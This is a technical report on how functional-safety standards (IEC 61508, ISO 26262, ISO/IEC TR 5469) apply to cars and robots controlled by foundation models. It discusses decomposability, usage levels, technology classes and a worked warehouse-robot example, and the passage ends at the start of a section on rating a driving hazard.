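# Certifying the Safety of Systems That Contain a Foundation Model

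## What the standards assume and what a foundation model changes

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with control systems, the electronics and software that must brake a car, stop a robot arm or shut off a motor before somebody gets hurt. Its two dominant standards are IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which applies to electrical and programmable systems in general, and ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which adapts the same approach to road vehicles. To certify a system, an assessor checks the developer's evidence against standards like these. This method was developed for systems that engineers specify and build piece by piece. A foundation model is instead a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and developers have begun to put such models in control of cars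 and robots.

One example in driving is Waymo's EMMA, which writes out its planned trajectory as text (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In robotics, researchers have studied Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 especially closely. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) considers assembly, inspection and work beside people, and concludes that these models cannot run as unconstrained controllers in factories, because a misread instruction could send an arm into somebody's workspace.

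### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In its basic guide to IEC 61508, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis shows that, to protect the operator's hand, once the cover rises by 5 mm the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. Stopping the blade this way is a safety function, meaning one that brings a machine to a safe state (here, a stationary blade), or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event.

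A separate risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how bad the injury would be (a bruise, an amputation) and how often people lift the cover. The result is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, and the blade's interlock gets SIL 2. Engineers must decide what the function does and how dependable it has to be before they start to design the system that performs it, and this order matters a great deal for a learned model.

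Safety functions fail in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a worn relay, and engineers can assign a rate to it. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in design or development, such as a forgotten requirement or a software bug, and only a change to the design or process removes it. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and the standards address them by requiring more rigorous methods of specification, review and testing at higher levels.

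A learned model's mistakes are systematic failures. The same weights given the same image will usually produce the same wrong answer, and replacing hardware won't fix it. The main guidance on such models is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that a deterministic model's outputs can still look probabilistic because the environment has more states than anyone can describe.

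The automotive version has the same structure, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is exposed to the situation and by how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Development then follows the V-model. Engineers break the vehicle-level safety goal into requirements for systems, then for hardware and software components. They then verify each component against its own requirement, integrate the components and test again. Salako and Muhammad stress that evidence about the whole vehicle is not enough, and that the developer has to produce software requirements,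 unit verification and integration tests at the component level.

The standards' vocabulary includes the idea that a system is made of parts. Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines an architecture as a representation that shows the building blocks, their boundaries and interfaces, and the requirements allocated to each block.

The standards assume that one can assign requirements, failures and evidence to separate parts of a system and then recombine them, with integration tests to catch what the recombination missed. This report calls that property decomposability. The standards do not make the stronger assumption that safe parts make a safe whole. IEC's guide states that one can judge safety only for the whole system in its environment, and it acknowledges that in complex electronics nobody can determine every failure mode or test all behaviour.

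### A pipeline and a single model

A conventional driving system is a pipeline. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and braking. An end-to-end system replaces the pipeline with one learned mapping, for instance from camera images to a trajectory.

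Guan and colleagues point out that many current "end-to-end" driving systems keep internal maps, object queries or occupancy grids. In their account, a system is end-to-end because the developer trains all of it together around the final driving behaviour. A diagram of an end-to-end network may therefore look quite modular. Whether the network is decomposable is a separate question, and "decomposable" has three senses worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways.

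### Can engineers assign requirements to parts?

Suppose the safety goal is that the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses ahead of it. In a pipeline, engineers can split this goal into requirements for each stage. Perception must report a pedestrian at some minimum distance and within a set number of milliseconds, prediction must include the path across the lane among the pedestrian's likely paths, planning must keep a stated clearance, and control must deliver the requested braking within a tolerance. Each requirement applies to a quantity passed between components, such as a position or a speed.

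The split has drawbacks, which are much of the reason developers moved to joint training. Guan and colleagues note that detection scores may be only weakly related to good planning. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a detector that passes on a box and a class label but drops the surrounding scene, which the planner could have used.

With a single model, the engineer can still require the model as a whole to produce trajectories that keep clear of pedestrians. But the engineer cannot allocate that requirement to parts of the network, because no part is dedicated to pedestrians. Guan and colleagues warn that even when the network exposes an intermediate output, such as a detected person, its correctness does not guarantee a safe action, because nothing forces the trajectory to depend on that output as an engineer would expect.

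The missing specification is arguably a bigger problem than the missing structure. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 lists the difficulties of verifying learned models, starting with the lack of any specification before training. The choice of training data and the loss function, which scores the model during training, take the place of a written description of behaviour. In ordinary safety software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. For a learned model, the engineer would have to trace "yield to pedestrians" to a collection of driving clips, and nobody can name the clips that contain that rule. The report also concludes that, because the definition of a safety function depends on the specification, a vague specification makes it harder even to decide what level of safety is tolerable.

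### Can engineers contain faults within parts?

Containment matters because redundancy calculations depend on it. If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Add one shared cause that disables both once in a hundred thousand demands, and joint failures become eleven times as frequent. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. They include common-cause failures, where one event disables two components, and cascading failures, where one component's failure causes another to fail. Under IEC 61508, if functions that share a system are not sufficiently independent, the strictest integrity level among them applies to the entire system. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018)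 largely addresses the same concern, including the conditions under which two independent elements may share a requirement at lower integrity levels (ASIL decomposition).

A fault in one stage of a pipeline can still spread to later stages. Kapse describes a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision. But the error crosses the interface as a visible wrong value, "green" when the light was red. A plausibility check can compare that value with a map or a second sensor, and an investigator can find it in the log after a crash.

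In a jointly trained network, an error passes through thousands of numbers that have no agreed meaning. Guan and colleagues argue that failures are hard to localise when the developer optimises the whole stack together. They regard this as a stronger form of the black-box complaint than the claim that learned systems are wholly uninterpretable, which they reject.

Locating a fault inside a foundation model is hard but sometimes possible. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined robot models that fail when a user rewords an instruction. Replacing a single internal feature removed 96.8% of the discrepancy in the predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. The language part of the model had represented the task correctly, but the action part had mishandled what it received. However, this diagnosis came after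 the failure, covered one kind of failure, and was made in experiments where the researchers knew the right answer. Containing the fault would require a barrier that stops the bad feature from reaching the wheels or the arm while the machine is running, and no such barrier exists inside the network.

Engineers can still contain most faults in the hardware and software around the network. TR 5469 separates the software that executes a model from the parameters that training produces. Existing methods cover the execution software and the chips much as they cover any other program or processor. According to an annex that reviews each IEC 61508 software technique, limits on module size and complexity also apply to the code that describes a model, with complexity counted in nodes, connections or layers rather than lines of code. Coding standards and rules about programming languages suit the supporting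 libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the models themselves. An engineer can therefore protect against a corrupted memory cell or a bug in the runtime, and can put a separate checking component, a guardrail, at the model's output. These measures do not contain a wrong driving decision that the parameters produce while everything is working as built.

### Can engineers test behaviours separately?

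A single model departs furthest from the standards on whether countermeasures can be verified separately. In conventional safety software, engineers match each hazard from the analysis to one or more countermeasures and design those countermeasures not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one alone. If a pipeline's traffic-light classifier improves, the planner's tests for a car cutting in from the next lane remain largely valid, because those tests give the planner a list of objects and don't depend on how the list was produced.

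TR 5469 calls the corresponding problem in learned models the non-separability of particular system behaviour. A developer worried about how a car handles cyclists at night might add clips of them to the training data. The clips may not have the intended effect, and no test can isolate their influence. Worse, training on them changes weights that also govern how the car treats a child on a crossing at noon. The developer can still test the two behaviours separately, but can't rely on earlier test results for one after retraining the model to change the other.

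Code coverage is also a less useful measure of testing for neural networks. In ordinary software, tests based on the problem correspond to some degree to tests based on the structure of the code, because programmers write branches for different cases. A neural network runs more or less the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute nearly every statement in the program. Full statement coverage therefore provides little evidence of how the system handles pedestrians.

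*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current modular assurance will reach its limits in fully autonomous vehicles, but says it could be extended by building on recent work that uses data to define the interfaces between learned components. This helps most where such interfaces still exist. When a single model turns camera input into a trajectory, requirements can be broken down only as far as the model's boundary, faults can be contained only outside it, and behaviours can no longer be tested separately.

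### From a small network to a foundation model

Most of this would have been true in 1989 of ALVINN, an early road-following network that Kapse describes. It took a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction. Nobody could assign a requirement to an individual hidden unit either. But a small network has the advantage of a narrow job, and it is small enough to analyse mathematically.

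Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, show how far those two advantages go. They trained small steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator, with between 5,152 and 101,888 artificial neurons, and wrote down a real requirement: no part of the car leaves its lane. With a 3.5 m lane and a 2.164 m car, that leaves 0.668 m on each side. A steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds, at speed v and with wheelbase L, pushes the car sideways by approximately

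y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

Setting y to 0.668 m allows the network a steering error of at most about 0.84 degrees at 20 mph. The analysis then covers every blend between matching images of the same spot in clear weather and in, say, fog. Bound propagation pushes this whole range of inputs through the trained weights and computes limits on the steering output that hold for every input in the range. On one road, this covered 133 positions in minutes on a single graphics processor. One network had passed when checked only under the conditions that a test campaign would capture, but its worst case lay at an intermediate strength of the weather effect.

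The result comes from a simulator, with one camera and constant speed, and Ghalan and colleagues fitted the constant T on one of their two roads. Still, an assessor would like to have this kind of argument, with a requirement, a derived limit and a calculation that covers untested conditions. The result also shows why a foundation model would take that argument away. The calculation needs more computation as the network grows, so Ghalan and colleagues had to distil small networks from a larger one before they could verify anything. InternVL3-8B, a general vision-language model that developers have adapted for driving, has roughly eight billion parameters.

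The standards also assume a narrow job, which a foundation model doesn't have. The developer of a lane-keeping network can at least say what the network is for. A foundation model is pretrained on images and text from many sources, without a driving task in mind. Developers want that breadth because they want a model that copes with situations nobody thought to list, such as an overturned trailer or an escaped horse. If they could specify all those cases, they would have much less reason to use the model. I doubt that writing requirements more carefully can resolve this tension, because the customer is buying the ability to handle cases that nobody specified.

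If data stand in for the specification, an assessor would want to read the pretraining data too. But a company that adapts somebody else's model often gets the weights and at most a general description of the pretraining corpus. One remedy in TR 5469 is to compare the hazard analysis with the distribution of the training data and check whether each hazard has enough examples. If the corpus is undocumented, the company can do this only for the fine-tuning set. It also can't rule out that the test scenes were in the corpus, in which case a good test score may partly reflect memorization.

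### Wording, context and fine-tuning

A model that takes instructions in language has an input that older controllers lacked. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested robot models in simulation with instructions that differed by as little as one word. π0.5 succeeded every time at "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time at "switch on the hot plate". It succeeded every time at "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time at "turn on the stove". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" changed the success rate by 44 points. Watts and Cui searched for such swings and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance, but a fall from 100% to 2% over 50 layouts is not. The study also included a version of π0 whose developers had trained it on rephrased instructions to prevent such swings, and its success rate still varied by up to 61 points.

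They found that adding the word "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. No fixed rule about that word can therefore suit both tasks, which bears directly on separability.

These rates measure task success, and a robot that fails to turn on a stove usually hurts nobody. The difficulty for an assessor is with sampling. Testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that should produce similar behavior, and try a few members of each. TR 5469's annex lists this technique as applicable to AI elements. Synonyms are a natural equivalence class, but here they produce very different behavior.

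A good score on reworded instructions can be misleading. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions lowered π0.5's success rate by about 19 points on single-arm tasks and 24 on two-arm tasks, but lowered that of an older model, ACT, by less than one point. The suggested explanation is that ACT does not use the instruction. Robustness to one kind of change also does not guarantee robustness to another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Cosmos Policy ranked second on general robustness to perturbation and fifth on reworded instructions. A car maker can avoid part of the problem by using a fixed prompt. For robots that take spoken orders, Watts and Cui used a second model to rewrite each instruction into wording that the robot handles well, which raised π0.5's score from 93.6% to 97.8% on the tasks in its fine-tuning set. However, assessors then have to evaluate another language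 model as well.

It is unclear how much of the evidence about a general model still applies after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a vehicle or robot. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that RecogDrive, a driving model built on InternVL3-8B, overlooked curbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, and planned unsafe trajectories as a result. They assembled 1,000 images of rare road scenes to measure this forgetting and report that it was substantial across the models they tried. Retraining all the weights caused the most forgetting. Freezing some layers, or training only a small add-on, preserved more knowledge but gave weaker driving performance. These results are less certain because language models graded the answers, and the grader used for the reported results belongs to the same family as the model that annotated the test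 set.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports the largest drop. Training on robot movements alone cut the vision-language model Qwen3-VL's score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture. The model had probably stopped answering questions rather than lost the ability to see objects, because POPE asks yes-or-no questions and guessing would score far above zero. Mixing in ordinary picture questions during training did not prevent the decline.

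*Simple Recipe Works* (2026), by contrast, found little forgetting in vision-language-action models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on one task after another, though forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of the recipe's ingredients. Forgetting thus seems to depend on the training method, and an assessor cannot predict it from the base model's record. IEC 61508 lets developers reuse software elements that have already been verified, which makes sense when the element stays the same after delivery. A fine-tuned model is a different element from the one its supplier tested, and it will probably need retraining. The last verification problem TR 5469 lists is drift, the gradual departure of real conditions from those in the training data, and the usual remedy is to retrain. Because behaviours are not separable, each retraining calls into question the test results for every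 hazard, including hazards unrelated to the new data.

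## Deciding what role the model plays under IEC 61508

An engineer putting a foundation model in a machine has to classify its role before choosing any methods. The same model could control when a robot stops, check the device that controls this, steer a robot that a separate device stops, or run where it cannot affect the safety equipment. The engineer has to show very different things in these four cases, and for some combinations no accepted method exists.

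### Failure rates for hardware, techniques for software

The required SIL does not depend on the controller's technology, so an AI system gets its SIL in the same way as a relay circuit. Braband and Schäbe (2020) point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers treat the controller as a black box during the hazard analysis and consider only the consequences of its faulty behaviour.

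Each SIL corresponds to a range of tolerable failure, measured in one of two ways. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand (probability of failure when needed) | High or continuous demand (dangerous failures per hour) |
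|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

No developer may set a failure target for a single system below the lower limits of the SIL 4 bands. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the third edition, explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

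For hardware, engineers calculate such figures by combining component failure rates, which software doesn't have. IEC concedes in the same draft that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets a developer claim the target for a safety function after meeting all the standard's requirements. Many of the software requirements are tables in Part 3, where each row rates a technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neither recommended nor discouraged, or not recommended.

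When a supplier describes software as suitable for SIL 3, it has used the techniques that the tables prescribe. Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), describes the aim as making the impact of systematic faults negligible, because reliability calculations cannot always include them. Experience suggests that using the prescribed techniques is good enough, but all of that experience comes from programs that people wrote to a specification.

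### What the 2010 edition says about AI

The edition in force, from 2010, has its entry on AI in row 5 of Table A.2 in Part 3, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The technique is rated "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, and is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it and agreeing the justification with the assessor.

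*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for Analog Devices, treats the row as advice against AI in general. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think it covers only AI that repairs faults in a control system while the system runs, which would make the system unpredictable. The next row gives dynamic reconfiguration the same rating for much the same reason. An AI system that performs the control function itself would be part of the design, not a reaction to a fault.

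The narrower reading fits the text better. Part 7 of the standard describes the technique as using rules that developers derive from the specifications and check against them. That sounds like older expert systems and has little to do with a model trained on web data. But this reading doesn't help a developer much, because all the other rows still apply, and they were written for ordinary programs. TR 5469 notes that both rows are under review for future editions.

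Braband and Schäbe propose avoiding the tables by treating the model's errors as random, provided they are statistically predictable, and counting them towards the limit on dangerous hardware failures. Suppose a SIL 2 function is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and the hardware accounts for 3 × 10⁻⁷, leaving 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the model. If the model has to recognise a person 60 times an hour, it may miss about one person in 86 million.

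One difficulty is testing for failures as rare as that number requires, which is a separate subject. A more basic one is that a random hardware failure affects one machine at a time, whereas every robot with the same weights may miss a person in the same badly lit aisle, on every pass. A limit on failures per hour is then valid only for a particular mix of aisles. Braband and Schäbe partly allow for this by requiring that training data represent the place of use and that all copies of the system operate in similar environments. They also require the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, which a company that has licensed another company's foundation model may be unable to do.

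### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a classification with two axes. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far anyone knows how to assure it:

- In class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing functional-safety standards.
- In class II, existing standards do not fully suffice, but the developer can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
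- In class III, existing standards do not suffice and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No known methods |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions, for example as a diagnostic | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No known methods |
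| B1 | Used only in development, where the function developed with it can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No known methods |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No known methods |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No known methods |
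| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. At level D, it may keep learning in service because nothing it learns can affect the safety function.

A product usually contains elements of several classes. The libraries that run a neural network are class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. To place a model in class II, the developer works through three stages: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer lists the properties the system needs (such as robustness), splits them into topics, finds a method for each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods.

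### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508-3 and comments on each technique's use with AI. The most common comment is that the technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well". This comment is given for black-box testing, interface testing, performance testing, fault trees, configuration management, regression testing, and timing guarantees such as a fixed maximum cycle time. These techniques depend on an element's inputs and outputs, or on how the team manages its work, so it makes little difference whether the element was written or trained.

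Techniques that depend on understanding the element's internals work less well. Formal proof is possible for parts of the code but hardly for a whole AI application. Static analysis works on the libraries and on the code that describes a model, but its results mean less than they would for ordinary code. Using certified tools is difficult during training, where developers rely on commercial frameworks such as TensorFlow, but less so afterwards, because a certified tool exists for converting the trained model into a program that runs on the machine. The annex rejects one technique outright, stateless software design, without giving a reason.

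Traceability is weak from the first link, between the system's safety requirements and those for the software. The annex gives the example of detecting all pedestrians, which would require defining every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Existing standards for safety sensors partly address this problem by defining person detection through measurable quantities, such as a number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a tolerance, regardless of the underlying technology.

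A note at the start of the annex limits all of this to class I elements, so a developer who cites Annex A to show that IEC 61508-3 covers a network's trained parameters has misread it. "Applicable" also means only that an engineer can carry out the technique, which may provide less assurance than before. Probabilistic testing, for instance, is applicable provided the developer defines a target probability and a test set that aims to be complete for the task, and defining these takes most of the effort.

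### One warehouse robot in four positions

A wheeled warehouse robot with an arm might use a vision-language-action model to fetch goods when a worker asks for them. One hazard is that the robot drives into somebody. The safety function is a protective stop that halts the wheels before contact, and in this example the risk assessment has assigned it SIL 2.

**Inside the safety function (A1).** The model processes the camera images and triggers the stop itself. If it misses a worker, no other device will trigger the stop, so every missed person is a dangerous failure. TR 5469 gives a similar example, in which a neural network estimates depth from the camera images of a mobile platform. Ordinary software converts the depth image into a 3D view, checks it for a safety violation and sends the stop signal. TR 5469 rates the network A1 and class II.

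Following that example, the developer of the fetching robot would have to define a correct output for each input and specify the range of inputs to test. They would also have to show that the training images match the warehouse, relate the model's performance to the standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance when testing will count as complete. The weights must stay frozen in service. Annex A adds that the safety plan should include a protocol for changing the model, written before any change is needed.

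**As a diagnostic (A2).** A conventional laser scanner now triggers the stop, and the model compares the scanner's readings with the camera images to detect a dirty or failed scanner. The reliability calculation determines how much the safety function relies on the model. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which alone meets only SIL 1. If the model catches 90% of these failures and the robot then stops, the dangerous failure rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the function reaches SIL 2. If the model actually catches only 40%, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the function remains at SIL 1.

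In this case the developer has to prove the detection rate, because the SIL depends on it. If the scanner reaches SIL 2 without the model, safety depends much less on the model, and TR 5469 allows the evaluation to change accordingly. In either case the developer must show that the model cannot suppress a stop. The third edition will be stricter here, because IEC lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2.

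**Outside the safety function but raising its demand rate (C).** The model drives the robot, and the scanner with its own safety controller stops it. Most developers would probably choose this arrangement, and clause 10.2 of TR 5469 covers its architectures. The model has no part in the stop, but it determines how often the robot must be stopped, and TR 5469 gives a change in demand rate as its example of level C.

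Suppose the scanner fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average and technicians test it once a year. A failure stays hidden for about half a year, so the probability that the scanner is not working at any given moment is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is within the SIL 2 band for low demand. If a conventional route planner heads for a worker once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 2,000 years. If a foundation model replaces that planner and heads for a worker every day, almost every scanner failure will lead to an accident before the next annual test, so accidents happen about once in 100 years. The safety function also now counts as high demand, where one failure in 100 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or SIL 1. The same scanner has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1 because of a change to software outside the safety function.

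That calculation covers only random failures. If the scanner also misses one approach in 1,000 because a pallet hides the worker's legs, one approach a day leads to an accident about every three years, and the accident rate rises with the frequency of approaches, with no upper limit.

The developer therefore has to show that the scanner is independent of the model. An upper limit on the demand rate is hard to defend when replacing one word of a request with a synonym can change the model's behaviour. It is safer to assume that the model places demands on the scanner continuously, and to choose a scanner that meets the SIL 2 failure rate for continuous demand. The developer must also show that every hazard the model can create has its own safety function, since a scanner that stops the wheels will not prevent the arm from dropping a crate on somebody. Listing all of these hazards is difficult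 when the model accepts any request.

**Fully segregated (D).** The robot works in a fenced area, and opening the gate cuts its power. A demand on the interlock occurs when someone opens the gate, so the model affects neither the interlock nor how often it is needed. The developer has to prove the segregation. If the model and the interlock share a computer, the developer must show that the model can't overwrite the interlock's memory or take its processor time. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors for this, and the 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on non-interference within a single computer that covers independence in space and time. The definition also includes "behaviour control", so the arm must not be able to throw a crate over the fence. If these conditions are met, ordinary methods suffice whatever the model's class, but the robot can no longer work among people.

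Developers may claim level D too readily because it is attractive. The *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its own AI at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown operates independently of it. But the AI informs the operators, and an operator who trusts a wrong forecast might ventilate too late, so the shutdown would have to act more often. That is an indirect effect, which is the definition of level C. TR 5469 allows either level, placing systems that advise a human supervisor at "Usage Level C or D".

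A developer may also want to use one model in two roles, such as driving the robot and checking the scanner. A single misperception could then both send the robot towards a worker and hide the fault in the scanner, so the two roles cannot be assessed as if they belonged to separate devices.

### The third edition

IEC has been revising the whole standard. Under its scope clause, the 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO and IEC are developing that technical specification from TR 5469. The clause omits class III software. The draft does not prohibit such software, but a developer who uses it in a safety function cannot claim conformity for it.

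A note to the clause allows the concept of SIL to apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a computer as suitable for SIL 3 even if it runs a model to which the standard does not apply. Under another note, the document makes no final SIL statement about a part of a safety function, so a "SIL 2 foundation model" would be a contradiction in terms.

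Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but the catalogue entry that records this date still listed the part as in development and gave no result. IEC's summary of the final draft still lists the clarification on AI and "software technology class" as a change to the scope, but it doesn't reproduce the clause, so it is unclear whether the clause still omits class III. The related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis and references to external guidance. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

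Part 3, on software, matters more for the choice of techniques, but it is less clear. Voting on it closed on the same day. IEC's list of main changes to Part 3 doesn't mention AI, so the list doesn't show what has happened to row 5. The list does mention guidance on "data driven systems", but the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft is about systems that engineers configure with application data, not about machine learning. In the version of that draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, the scope clause names all three classes but is too garbled to tell whether Part 3 applies to classes II and III.

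Class II depends on the three parts of TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project record for Part 1, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The committee registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024. Part 3 has reached the committee draft stage, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. The third edition may well appear before TS 22440 does, and developers of class II software would then have to work from drafts.

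### Can a foundation model be class II?

The answer matters because class III rules out every usage level except D. It also depends on a definition that drew criticism before ISO and IEC published it. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, discusses a draft of TR 5469. In it, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the accident insurers' research institute objected that the technology class depends solely on compliance with functional-safety standards and not on the features of the technology. They pointed out that the report was being written because those standards did not address AI. They suggested that the draft's section on the properties of AI systems would be a better basis. They also objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the system and its application.

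No direct reply has appeared, but the published TR 5469 partly answers both points. According to a note to the classification, the factors in clause 8, such as explainability, the complexity of the environment and the maturity of the technology, are highly relevant to it. The note doesn't explain how they should change the result. The hazard analysis already covers risk through the SIL, so the usage level doesn't have to measure it again. Still, the classification table has the same entry for a class II model at SIL 1 and at SIL 3, though the developer surely needs stronger evidence at SIL 3.

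Defining a class by the available methods has some merit, because whether an assessor can approve a model depends on what methods exist. A model can move from class III to class II when someone invents a suitable method. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. Software seemed less transparent than relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and a change could introduce new ones. Industry then developed methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. The comparison has a weakness, though, because engineers could always check a controller's program against a specification.

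The case for class II begins with its definition, which requires only that the developer identify suitable methods. TR 5469 accepts this for two deep neural networks, including the depth network on the mobile platform. Its worked analysis for that network lists criteria such as "pixel level KPIs" and "statistical analysis" without thresholds. By that standard almost any model might qualify. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise expects "alternative safety arguments" to fill the gap between AI methods and the conventional standards. New measurements could supply some of the evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes several for AI agents, including the rate of unsafe actions and whether a person can interrupt the agent, and presents them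 as possible input to a functional-safety analysis.

The case against is that the questions from the depth-network example are harder to answer for the fetching robot's model. A developer can measure the depth network's correct output, which is the true distance to each point in the image. For "tidy up this aisle", countless movements are acceptable and countless others are dangerous, and no instrument can measure which are which. Tests of the depth network need to cover pictures of warehouses, while tests of the robot's model need to cover those pictures combined with any sentence a worker might say. If the supplier has not documented the pretraining data, nobody can tell whether the place of use differs from it. The developer is also supposed to explain how design choices in the model map to the safety requirements, but the supplier made those choices for other purposes. A measured rate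 of unsafe actions does not answer these questions, because somebody first has to define "unsafe" and choose the situations in which to count.

The model's job therefore matters more than its size. If a developer freezes a foundation model, gives it one fixed prompt and uses only its answer to whether a person is in the marked zone, the inputs are limited and the answer can be checked. Class II is then defensible, at least at a low SIL, although the undocumented pretraining data remain a problem and a smaller network would probably be easier to assure. A model that chooses movements in response to open-ended requests belongs in class III for now, because no adequate method exists for several of the properties in TR 5469's example.

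This creates a difficulty when the model drives the robot and a scanner stops it, because that arrangement is level C and the table lists no known methods for class III at level C. Yet conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment are one of the three subjects in the scope of TR 5469, so the table was almost certainly not meant to rule the arrangement out. The solution is to argue for level D. If the developer has designed the stop for continuous demand, the model cannot worsen the random failure rate by making demands more often. The model's actions could still happen to fall in the scanner's blind spots, and there may be hazards that no safety function covers. An assessor who accepts level D for a robot that moves among people is accepting the developer's claim that there are no such blind spots or hazards.

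## Applying ISO 26262 to a learned driving model

Under ISO 26262, a car maker starts from a hazard, derives requirements for each piece of software, and develops that software with the methods listed in Part 6. The standard has no usage levels or technology classes. The example hazard in this section is that a driverless car travelling through a town at 50 km/h fails to brake for a crossing pedestrian. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A missed pedestrian can fall under either, and this section treats it as a malfunction of the braking function.

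### Rating the hazard

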